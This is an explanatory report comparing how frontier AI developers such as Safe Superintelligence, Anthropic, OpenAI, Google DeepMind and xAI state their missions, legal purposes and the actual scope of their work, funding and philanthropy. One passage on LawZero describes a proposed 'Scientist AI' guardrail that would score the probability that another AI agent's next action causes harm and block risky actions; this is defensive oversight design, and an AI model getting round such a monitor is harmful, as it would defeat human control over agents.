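# Single-issue and broad public-purpose missions at frontier AI companies

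## What a company's mission, legal purpose and scope are

Frontier AI developers are the companies and institutes that train AI systems at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Nearly all of them publish a sentence or two about why they exist, and these statements vary widely in scope. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever started with two others in 2024, describes itself as a laboratory with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". (Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people at almost every kind of thinking.) Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives its mission as "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". One of the places this mission appears is *Finding humour in AI*, a Google DeepMind web page about a team member's creative work with generative AI, which is a subject Safe Superintelligence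 would probably not cover.

The difference could matter in ordinary decisions. A board with a single-issue mission can turn down a product or a grant because it does not serve that mission, and an outsider can check whether the company's work still does. Many activities could count as benefiting humanity, so directors with that aim need other grounds for choosing among them. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reported a similar complaint from experts, who think Anthropic's governance leaves the company wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it benefits society. But a broad aim also gives a company a reason to act on harms, such as those to jobs or elections, that a narrow aim might leave outside its business.

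### Three things that can come apart

In this report, an organisation's mission is the aim it publicly says it exists to serve, whether or not the law binds it to that aim. Its legal purpose is the aim in its founding documents, which its directors must or may pursue. Its scope is the range of products, research, grants and public causes it takes on. Readers can find the mission on the organisation's website, the legal purpose in its certificate of incorporation, and the scope by looking at how it spends money and assigns staff.

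Google's old motto, "Don't Be Evil", was a public aim with no legal purpose behind it. The motto featured prominently in the company's 2004 share prospectus but, as Ortutay points out, it did not bind Google.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a mismatch of another kind. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has traced its legal history. In April 2023 xAI became a benefit corporation under Nevada law, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". It ended that status in May 2024. A purpose so wide would cover planting forests, yet xAI's business in those months was building Grok, its family of language models. It did not acquire the social network X until March 2025.

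xAI itself now belongs to Musk's rocket company, and Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, refer to it as SpaceXAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its sale of shares to the public, opens with a mission to "make life multiplanetary", to understand the universe and to carry consciousness to the stars. Most readers would guess from this that the company mainly builds rockets. The accounts suggest otherwise, and they also show that the answer depends on what one counts. In 2025 satellite internet brought in about 61% of revenue and AI about 17%. AI took about 61% of capital spending.

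A company with a narrow mission can also sell a wide range of products. A company whose only aim was safe superintelligence could sell chatbots, coding tools and advertising, and defend each as a way to pay for the research. Safe Superintelligence may yet have to defend a product of its own. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that the company might be about to show its first product. Selling a language model would widen the company's scope without changing its mission, though it would fit poorly with its stated focus on "one product".

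A single-issue developer has one task as its stated aim, here safe or aligned AI, and declines most other work. (Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend.) A broad public-purpose developer has a general public good as its stated aim, such as the benefit of humanity, with safety as one part of it. The definition of single-issue includes declining most other work because a company that announces one task but does many others is not single-issue in any useful sense.

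### Ends and means

Many missions state both an end, which is the state of affairs the company wants, and a means of getting there. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives its legal purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Benefiting humanity is a very broad end, and developing and maintaining AI responsibly is a much narrower means to it. A malaria vaccine programme that involved no AI would serve the end but not by the stated means, so directors could place it inside or outside the purpose depending on which part they emphasised. The two parts can also change separately. Willison (2026) found that Anthropic's 2021 certificate had the same means and a differently worded end.

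OpenAI's mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence [AGI] benefits all of humanity", but the mission doesn't specify how to do so. OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* treats the means as a separate plan, which Fortune (2026) quotes as "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI and share the benefits". The OpenAI Charter, an earlier statement of principles, is looser still. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and adds that OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to reach the same outcome. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, a protest against OpenAI's restructuring, reproduces this passage. On the Charter's wording, OpenAI could stop building AGI and still be pursuing its mission.

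Safe Superintelligence's goal is the same as its product. It calls safe superintelligence "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap". If a rival got there first, the world would have safe superintelligence, but the company would not have built its only product. The company's statement doesn't specify who should benefit from the superintelligence or what it is for.

The scope of these companies' work varies at least as much as the wording of their missions. Safe Superintelligence had no revenue in July 2026 and no plan to sell AI products soon, according to *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. Google DeepMind lists work on protein structures, DNA, weather forecasts, global mapping and simulated worlds. Much of OpenAI's breadth comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* mentions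 a $50 million fund, and the Foundation has since committed a further $25 billion, which it will divide between health and "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against AI's risks.

The table puts five developers side by side, in their own current words where possible.

| Developer | Stated end | Stated means | Scope in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | "A safe superintelligence" | Building it directly, with safety and capabilities "in tandem" | Research; no revenue as of July |
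| Anthropic | "The long-term benefit of humanity" | "Responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" | Claude models and products, safety research, a pledge of stock to a public-benefit fund |
| OpenAI | AGI that "benefits all of humanity" | Mainly building safe AGI and sharing the benefits | ChatGPT and other products, research, the Foundation's grants |
| Google DeepMind | "To benefit humanity" | "Build AI responsibly" | Gemini models, Google products, a wide range of science |
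| xAI, within SpaceX | "To understand the true nature of the universe" (one of SpaceX's three aims) | "Truth-seeking" AI | Grok, X and data centres, beside the parent's rockets and satellites |

By these definitions, only Safe Superintelligence is a single-issue developer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are broad public-purpose developers. xAI fits neither description well. Its aim of understanding the universe is very broad but not obviously a public good in the sense the other companies intend, and its mission statement does not mention safety.

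### What breadth gets confused with

A company with an unusual legal form does not necessarily have an unusually public-spirited aim. In an ordinary corporation, such as Google DeepMind's parent Alphabet, shareholders elect the directors, who run the company mainly for the shareholders' financial interest. Gad Weiss of New York University, writing for the corporate-governance institute ECGI, argues that these directors can still justify taking care over safety as a way to protect the company's long-term value, and that courts would probably defer to them.

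A nonprofit has no owners to pay. It may earn money, but it has to spend that money on its charitable purpose.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company and a stated public benefit. This duty is weaker than a duty to put the public first, and it doesn't specify which interest should prevail. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, Gadinis said, refusing his offer would have breached their duties to shareholders because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. A public benefit charter is meant to free directors from having to accept such an offer.

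A purpose trust holds property to serve a purpose, whereas most trusts hold it for named people. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company but control a special class of shares that pays nothing and generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the board.

Companies can also combine these forms. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, that controls a PBC, OpenAI Group. The Foundation appoints every director of the PBC, although it held about 26% of the shares when this structure took effect in October 2025.

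A company's legal form does not determine how broad its mission is. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) found the aims of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic "remarkably similar", although the three operate respectively under an ordinary corporation, a public benefit corporation (PBC) with a nonprofit above it, and a PBC with a trust. Narrow missions also occur under different legal forms. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, a nonprofit that does research but does not train frontier systems, wants to make superintelligence "safe by design". Safe Superintelligence, which is funded by investors, has a similar aim. A company can also keep presenting a broad mission after its legal status changes. xAI gave up its legal purpose in 2024, but SpaceX still presents Grok as part of Musk's mission to help humanity understand the universe.

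A narrow aim doesn't guarantee caution either. Safe Superintelligence plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) covers a deal with the chipmaker that, according to 智东西, should multiply Safe Superintelligence's computing power by ten within twelve months. A single focus does nothing to enforce the promise about safety, though the promise may well be sincere. A company that misjudged how far ahead its safety work was would be putting all its effort into building a dangerous system as fast as it could.

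Breadth is just as poor a guide to commitment to safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that Anthropic wanted both to claim a "Big Mission" and to sound like a normal company, and that it played down how much it would give up for safety. That may be a little harsh, since companies write prospectuses for investors and their lawyers have reasons to make them dull. Still, Mowshowitz had to go through the body of the filing to form a view, because he could not have judged this from the purpose clause on the cover.

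Safe Superintelligence has no revenue, but it had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes, and its investors presumably hope for a return. The company claims to be insulated from "short-term commercial pressures", which is compatible with very large profits later. Anthropic's founders see less conflict between safety and profit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, sets out their belief that safety and commercial success go together, and that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. If they are right, Anthropic would not have to give up much profit for safety. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

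Lévesque argues that the companies resolve such tensions in favour of financial interest, whatever their legal form. This is a serious criticism of broad missions, but her comparison covers three developers that all have broad aims, so it cannot show whether a narrow aim would have withstood financial pressure better.

### One aim or two

Almost any of these companies could adopt the phrase "safe AI that benefits everyone", and it is a good test of the definitions. It seems to contain two logically separate aims, because either could be achieved without the other. An AI system might do exactly what its owner intends and harm nobody, yet benefit only one shareholder. Another might give free medical advice to billions of people while carrying a risk of catastrophe that its makers cannot rule out.

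A company with a broad public-purpose mission might still treat it as a single-issue one. Its leaders may think that safety is the hard part and that the benefits will spread by themselves once the system works. "Benefits everyone" is then a prediction, and nobody at the company has to work on spreading the benefits.

A company's spending is a better guide to the scope of its mission than the mission's grammar. OpenAI's plan uses two verbs, "build" and "share", and the Foundation divides its $25 billion along similar lines, between AI resilience and curing diseases. Grants for curing diseases make sense only if benefit is an aim in its own right, so OpenAI belongs with the broad public-purpose developers. A company that used the same mission wording but paid only for safety research and the system itself would be closer to a single-issue developer.

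The scope of a mission to build safe AI also depends on what "safe" means. Some people count mass unemployment, or the concentration of power in a few hands, as safety problems. If a company's leaders take that view, the mission already covers most of what "benefits everyone" would add, even though its wording is narrower.

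## Developers with one stated aim

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he took part in a failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. In June he started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. Their launch statement is a little over 200 words long and is still most of what the company has published about itself. In it, the founders call SSI the first "straight-shot" laboratory, meaning that it would aim directly at superintelligence without first selling weaker products as other companies do.

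### What a laboratory gains by selling nothing

Most AI companies sell access to one model while they develop the next. They need computing power to run the model for customers, engineers to maintain it and salespeople to find buyers, and their researchers spend part of their time on features that customers want. The founders of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) hoped to avoid these demands. A company with no product has no launch dates to meet or customer requests that compete with research. It can also hire a small team for one task, and SSI advertised for people who would work on superintelligence "and nothing else".

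Sutskever put rough numbers on the argument in November 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. SSI had raised $3 billion by then, much less than its rivals. But he said the rivals spend much of their money on inference (running finished models for users) and on product staff and features, so the gap in what is left for research is "a lot smaller". Patel replied that, by public estimates, companies like OpenAI were spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Such a company would have outspent SSI by more than three to one even if SSI had spent its entire $3 billion on experiments over two years. Sutskever didn't dispute the estimate. He said that larger companies split their computing among many more projects, which is plausible but hard to check from outside.

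Sutskever also argued that researchers don't need the largest computer to show that a new idea works. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped to create in 2012, used two graphics processors. No experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. Patel pointed out that the transformer became famous only after people had validated it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. He had already said that more computing helps anyone who wants to build the best system, and a company whose one product is superintelligence presumably does. Having no products to sell in the meantime therefore helps SSI most while it is looking for an idea. Once it has one, it needs the large sums that its rivals earn partly from customers.

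### Investors in place of customers

SSI says its "business model" insulates it from commercial pressure, but its founding statement does not describe that model. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the company was just focusing on research for now and that the answer "will reveal itself". So far, the insulation has come from investors who are willing to wait.

SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Fudzilla's *Safe superintelligence raises a billion* (2024). It raised another $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion, a sixfold rise in seven months for a company that had released nothing. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026), an analysis by a forecasting company, found no later valuation. Nvidia invested in July 2026, but neither company disclosed the amount. eWeek's *Nvidia Invests Reported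 $5B in Ilya Sutskever’s SSI* cites Bloomberg for the $5 billion in its title and TechCrunch for "multiple billions". If Bloomberg is right, SSI has raised about $8 billion, or about $160 million for each of its roughly 50 employees. Globes reported a slightly lower total of $7 billion.

SSI has also lost one of its three founders, Gross, who was in charge of computing power and fundraising in 2024 and left on 29 June 2025. Sutskever told staff and investors, in a notice that appears in Safe Superintelligence's *Updates* (2025), that he was now formally chief executive and Levy was president. He also mentioned rumours of companies wanting to buy SSI and said he was "focused on seeing our work through". According to FutureSearch, Meta had reportedly tried to acquire the company that month, and Gross went to Meta's superintelligence laboratory.

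These events are mixed evidence for the founders' theory. A single aim gave Sutskever a clear reason to turn down a buyer with other plans, and he seems to have done so when selling would have made him extremely rich. But the aim didn't stop a co-founder from joining a competitor with a huge consumer business.

### Second thoughts about the straight shot

By November 2025 Sutskever was less sure that SSI would go straight to superintelligence. When Patel asked whether that was still the plan, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He said SSI might change course because superintelligence could take a long time to arrive and because he saw a lot of value in having the most powerful AI "out there impacting the world".

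His main argument for the straight shot was that companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs on them, while a laboratory that stays out can wait until it is ready. His argument against it was that people, including most who work on AI, need to see powerful AI to understand it. He said that reading an essay about what AI will do is incomparable with watching an AI do it. Over the previous year he had come to think it more important to release AI incrementally and in advance, and he said, with some hedging, that this might change SSI's plans.

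Patel's stronger objection was that he could not think of another engineering discipline in which people made the end product safer mainly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aeroplanes now crash less often, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, mostly because people used these things, noticed failures and corrected them. A company that releases nothing can't learn from its product's failures in public use.

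Sutskever replied that any plan would include a gradual release, and that the open question was what to release first. He also described superintelligence as less finished than the word suggests, comparing it to a brilliant and eager 15-year-old who knows very little yet but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Deployment would then involve a period of trial and error. This answers part of Patel's objection, but it weakens the original case for insulation, because if the system does much of its learning on the job, some of the safety work also has to happen during deployment, among users and competitors.

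The interview also shows that a narrow mission can leave basic questions open. SSI has one of the narrowest missions in the industry, but 17 months after its founding, its chief executive, Sutskever, had not settled what "safe" in its name should mean. He suggested that companies should aim for AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life", partly because he expects AI itself to be sentient. Patel objected that most sentient beings would then eventually be AIs, so the criterion might do little for human control. Sutskever accepted that it might not be the best criterion. He also wanted some cap on the power of the strongest systems but was not sure how to impose it. It is reasonable to be unsure about both questions.

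### The Nvidia deal and the August rumour

On 27 July 2026, SSI and Nvidia (2026) announced a long-term partnership. Nvidia is investing in SSI and giving it access to its new Vera Rubin computing systems. SSI plans to have ten times as much computing by the middle of 2027. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, reported SSI's explanation that its research was now worth scaling. A year earlier, Sutskever had told his staff, "We have the compute." Both statements may have been true at the time, because testing an idea takes much less computing than training a full-sized system on it.

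The deal changes whom SSI depends on more than how much it depends on others. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips until then, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*, which credits the Wall Street Journal. Google's parent Alphabet and Nvidia were both shareholders by April 2025, according to a source cited in Reuters's *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. So the companies that supply SSI's computing also own part of it, and Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, a direct competitor. Globes thought Nvidia would probably get its money back through SSI's purchases of processors. SSI has also agreed to help Nvidia develop its present and future computing platforms. That work could produce better computers for SSI, but it also serves Nvidia's plans, and SSI, which promised to focus on one thing, will have to watch how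 much time it takes.

A month later many people expected SSI's first model. Gavin Baker, the founder of the investment firm Atreides, had said on a podcast that SSI planned to release one in August. On 25 August Martin Casado, a partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted that he had just received access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year, but he did not name the developer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) traced how other people connected his post to SSI, including a commentator who said his information was unverified. Globes repeated a claim that the model could update its own weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) while reading a document. SSI confirmed none of this, and neither Baker nor Casado was a neutral source, because both their firms hold shares in SSI.

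As of 26 November 2026, SSI had released no model, product, research paper or public demonstration, according to FutureSearch (2026), which adds that further rumours in October also came to nothing. FutureSearch gives a 3% chance that SSI will release or announce anything before the end of the year, and a 40% chance that it will show the public nothing through 2028. FutureSearch puts the next most likely outcome, a research paper or demonstration, at 30%. I would not rely heavily on the exact percentages, since FutureSearch's timeline dates the Patel interview to July 2026, eight months too late.

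FutureSearch expects SSI to reach a frontier-class model around June 2030. If that is roughly right, SSI aims to be a frontier developer but is not one yet. Outsiders cannot rule out that it is much further ahead or behind than this suggests.

### What an outsider can check

SSI's website consists of the founding statement, a contact link and a page of updates about funding, leadership and computing deals. The founders describe SSI as an American company, but they don't say whether it is an ordinary corporation or a public benefit corporation. They name no board of directors and publish no safety policy, such as a list of the dangerous abilities that would make them stop training a model. They also don't disclose who holds the voting shares, so outsiders cannot tell whether investors could have forced a sale to Meta. A determined reader could probably obtain SSI's certificate of incorporation,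 since it is normally a public record in the state where a company registers. The certificate might show what SSI's legal purpose is, but it would reveal little about how the directors understand that purpose.

Anyone can verify SSI's promise to stay out of the market, because it has nothing for sale. The promise that safety will always "remain ahead" of capabilities is much more important, but checking it would require some measure of both, and SSI has published neither. The only outside party known to have looked closely at SSI's work is Nvidia, which wants to sell it chips and says that it invested after "obtaining rare access into the company's closely guarded research". SSI has announced no similar access for independent safety researchers.

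Sutskever has said very little about the research. He told Patel that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely", and in July 2026 he said only that the work concerned "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions". There is a respectable safety argument for this secrecy, because publishing a route to more powerful AI would help less careful developers follow it. But secrecy also protects the value of the investors' shares, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart. In either case, SSI could still publish a safety policy without revealing any technical method.

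Journalists have described SSI's work in phrases that do not appear in its founding statement. SiliconANGLE describes the company as working "for the benefit of humanity", and Globes describes a language model "with a conscience".

### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. LawZero also has one safety aim, but it is a nonprofit and sells no products. It began with more than a dozen researchers and about $30 million from donors. SSI has raised over 250 times as much. By the estimate Patel quoted, a company like OpenAI would spend LawZero's starting budget on experiments in about two days.

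SSI wants to build a superintelligence that can go out and do jobs, while LawZero is trying to build a system without goals of its own, which Bengio calls Scientist AI. He thinks that AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals by taking actions, are the main source of danger. Scientist AI would explain observations and estimate how likely a statement is to be true. One use would be as a guardrail on other companies' agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was low enough. LawZero could therefore succeed without ever owning the most powerful AI in the world, provided that its owners adopted the guardrail.

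Bengio and his colleagues published the reasoning behind Scientist AI before LawZero opened, so other researchers can criticise the design. SSI's founders therefore chose secrecy when their single aim did not require it. LawZero also has no shareholders who might eventually press for a product, though its donors can stop giving.

The two organisations are more alike in their need for outside funding to work at a larger scale. Bengio said at the launch that a guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent it was checking. LawZero planned to show that its method works on a small scale, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of frontier systems. SSI reached a similar point in July 2026. Having no customers had given its researchers two years without product deadlines, but they still needed outside money and chips to go further.

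## Developers that state a broad public purpose

Like LawZero, OpenAI began as a nonprofit with donors and nothing to sell. Ilya Sutskever was its research director, Yoshua Bengio was one of its advisers, and its backers had committed $1 billion. But its aim was much broader than the ones Sutskever and Bengio later chose for their own organisations. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) set out to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and said it could do so without needing to make money. It also promised to encourage its researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world.

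Safety had a small place in the statement. The founders warned that human-level AI could do great damage if built or used incorrectly. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted for the Future of Life Institute on the same day, includes a copy of the statement in which the founders wanted AI to spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". OpenAI's own page now has only "as possible". It isn't clear whether the wording changed later or the two versions differed from the start.

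### How OpenAI reworded its mission

A US charity has to describe its mission in its yearly tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether the charity still qualifies for its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's nine returns for 2016 to 2024 and finds five revisions to the description. The table sets the main versions beside the mission statements OpenAI published elsewhere.

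| Text | Aim | Safety | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding statement, 2015 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole" | A warning about damage; "as is possible safely" in one copy | No need for a financial return |
| Early "About" page, undated | "Build safe AGI" and spread its benefits | Part of the aim | Nonprofit |
| Charter, 2018 | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | A separate principle below the mission | Expects to need "substantial resources" |
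| Return for 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that "benefits humanity" | "Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | No need for a financial return |
| Returns for 2022 and 2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | In the aim and in the sentence after it | No need for a financial return |
| Return for 2024 | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

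OpenAI came closest to a single-issue mission in the "About" page from when it had 60 researchers and engineers. Its task was to build safe AGI, much as SSI's is to build safe superintelligence, though OpenAI also wanted to spread the benefits.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that "safely" was missing from the mission in OpenAI's tax return for 2024, which Sam Altman signed in November 2025. He linked the removal to OpenAI's change into a more profit-focused business. OpenAI had added the word only in the return for 2022, though Fortune reported that it was in every earlier return. The older returns mentioned "safe AI technology", so the return for 2024 was the first whose mission didn't mention safety in any form.

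OpenAI's Charter had used almost the same words as the new, shorter mission statement since 2018, with the commitments on safety underneath. Not For Private Gain quoted the sentence from OpenAI's articles of incorporation in April 2025, seven months before Altman signed the return. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI copied its established mission into the tax form and left out the principles that accompany it in the Charter. Elsewhere in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the description of the year's work still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" and mentions a new committee to oversee safety and security. This makes the deletion less dramatic than some headlines suggested. It does not resolve Ebrahim's practical worry that it will be hard to hold the boards of the Foundation and the company to account for safety when neither mission mentions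 it.

The same edit removed the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which may matter more and was still in the mission in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023. Outsiders can find out whether a company has investors who expect a return much more easily than they can find out whether it benefits humanity. OpenAI had already dropped another promise that outsiders could check, to share its plans and capabilities openly, from the return for 2018. Every version of the mission kept the aim of benefiting humanity.

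In its Charter, OpenAI promised that if another careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. It suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five principles for the same mission: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They don't include the promise to stop competing. Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", but he doesn't specify what would trigger this.

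### What the OpenAI Foundation pays for

In 2024 OpenAI's nonprofit gave away $7.6 million. In March 2026 its chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year, about 130 times the 2024 figure. Part of this money counts towards the Foundation's $25 billion commitment.

| Programme | Sums announced by September 2026 | What the money is for |
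|---|---|---|
| Life sciences and curing diseases | $100 million, then more than $125 million | Alzheimer's disease; open scientific data |
| Jobs and economic futures | $250 million | Research on work and prosperity |
| AI resilience | More than $130 million, not yet final in June | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety, young people |
| People-First AI Fund | $50 million, and $50 million more for 2026 | Community organisations in the United States |

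The newsletter Sources reported the amounts for Alzheimer's and economic futures. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes a first round of community grants, totalling $40.5 million, for 208 organisations to spend as they liked.

Some of these grants have little to do with building AI. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes one project that will measure how the body absorbs small molecules, so that researchers can predict which drugs will fail, and another that will try to obtain the regulatory files of abandoned drugs and publish them. The paper explains that these projects are being funded because no single company or university has enough incentive to create such data, even when the public value is enormous. That is a good reason for a foundation with a general public aim to fund them, but a single-issue safety developer would have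 little reason to do so.

The sums in the table total about $700 million. AI resilience accounts for $130 million, less than a fifth, and model safety is only one of its four areas. Wojciech Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, defines model safety as work on whether systems are truthful, reliable and aligned with what people intend. He wants to fund alignment research and independent institutions that can test models. The Foundation has not published how much of the $130 million will go to model safety, so its spending on the subject that dominated OpenAI's early "About" page could be quite small. The company pays for its own safety research separately.

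### Anthropic's wider range

Anthropic introduced itself in 2021 as an AI safety and research company. Its first website described research as its focus for the time being, and the founders expected to find commercial uses for their work later. It released its first Claude model to the public in 2023. It now sells Claude to consumers, programmers and large businesses, studies how people use AI at work, and lobbies governments. In 2025, for example, it endorsed SB 53, a California bill that required large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

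Anthropic's legal purpose hardly changed as the company grew from a research group into one of the world's largest businesses. The stated means stayed the same, but the goal changed from humanity's cultural, social and technological improvement to its long-term benefit. OpenAI revised its mission statement five times, partly because it contained specific promises that no longer fit the company. Anthropic's purpose never mentioned publishing or profit, so the company could grow without rewriting it.

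Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains how the company divides its public work. Safety research, biomedical research and discounts on Claude for nonprofits benefit the public and have some commercial value, so they stay inside the company. For other work, Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund in October 2026. If stockholders approve, the Fund will hold 5% of Anthropic's shares, and the board may add another 2% for every 50% that the company's value rises above a set baseline.

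Suppose Anthropic is worth $100 at the baseline, so the Fund's 5% is worth $5. If the company's value rises to $150 and the board adds the 2%, the Fund's 7% is worth $10.50, more than double the original $5.

Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading in November. At that value, 5% is about $75 billion. Anthropic's seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their own equity, worth $112 billion at the price in the share sale, but their pledge doesn't bind the company.

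How the money will be used is much less certain. Anthropic says the Fund might make large donations to existing nonprofits or give money directly to "specific populations". It mentions workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that problem. It also rules out using the Fund's shares for lobbying or political donations, though the company can still lobby. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, found that the companies had not settled how their plans would work, how open they would be or who would choose the beneficiaries. Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, told them he was hopeful but that it was "all so abstract".

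The Fund's legal form also leaves Anthropic a lot of freedom. It is a wholly owned company rather than a charity because Anthropic wants to be able to switch between kinds of giving. The OpenAI Foundation has less freedom because it is a nonprofit. The Fund is separate from Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors and doesn't give out money.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind adopted a similarly broad purpose without either kind of fund. Its founders used to say they planned to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. This was a narrow task with an almost unlimited purpose, within which the laboratory pursued science most seriously. Its best-known result is AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Mahajan and Trefethen, who work for a competitor's foundation, say AlphaFold 2 transformed the field, and many drug-discovery programmes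 now use such predictions.

DeepMind worked much more on consumer products after Google bought it in 2014, and especially after Google merged it with the Google Brain research team in 2023. The Gemini models now run in Google's search engine and office software. The current mission covers AlphaFold and an email assistant equally well. But pursuing a public cause through AlphaFold, unlike giving a grant to a hospital, took years of specialised research and required DeepMind's researchers to build a new kind of system.

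### Products, causes and gifts

Developers with a broad public purpose expand their work by adding products, taking up new public causes and donating money separately from their core business. These activities have very different effects on how the developers build AI.

New products do the most to change how a developer pursues a broad mission. A company that sells a coding assistant trains its models to write code, buys computers to run them, employs people to keep customers happy and learns from what users do. At OpenAI, products shape the company's idea of safety as well as its budget. Altman describes its strategy of "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems in stages so that the company and society can learn from each one, as one of its most important discoveries. He says the strategy came out of the company's nervousness about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, and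 he now considers that nervousness misplaced.

The effect of a public cause depends on how the company pursues it. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (2026) describes a programme that gives vetted developers and US government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model, for work such as preparing for pandemics. The cause affects which model the company offers and who may use it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes a programme of AI tools, training and technical help for the operators of essential US services. This mainly affects who gets help using the models. Anthropic's research on jobs may lead to good policy advice, but there is no obvious reason it would change Claude's training.

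Of the ways a developer can pursue a public purpose, giving money away has the least effect on the safety of its models. If the OpenAI Foundation funded a cure for Alzheimer's disease, OpenAI's next model would be no safer or more dangerous. Grants for independent testing are the main exception, because a tester who finds a serious fault might persuade the company to fix it. Philanthropy can also take people away from the company's core work. Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who started the team behind its reasoning models, left frontier research in March 2026 to run the Foundation's resilience programme.

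The headline sums can therefore mislead. A promise of $112 billion is evidence about how generous Anthropic's founders are, and possibly about their values, but it is much weaker evidence about how Anthropic will test a model or decide when to release it.

### Learning, or room to grow

A sympathetic observer could see this history as a company learning from experience. In the clearest account, Zaremba writes that the early OpenAI team thought making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment. They still consider alignment central but "only one part of the puzzle". The argument has merit. An AI system that does exactly what its user wants could still put many people out of work. If one company's models refuse to help make a pathogen, somebody may get that help from another company's model. Altman makes the same point when he calls for defences against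 any pathogen, whichever AI system helped to make it.

The tax returns complicate Zaremba's account. By 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit had already sponsored a study of basic income, research on AI's economic effects and programmes in education, so its interest in these subjects predates 2026. But it had very little to spend on them, and its grants in 2023 came to $2.6 million. The large programmes followed the restructuring of October 2025, which Taylor says opened the way to "significant resources". At least part of what looks like learning may therefore be the result of having more money.

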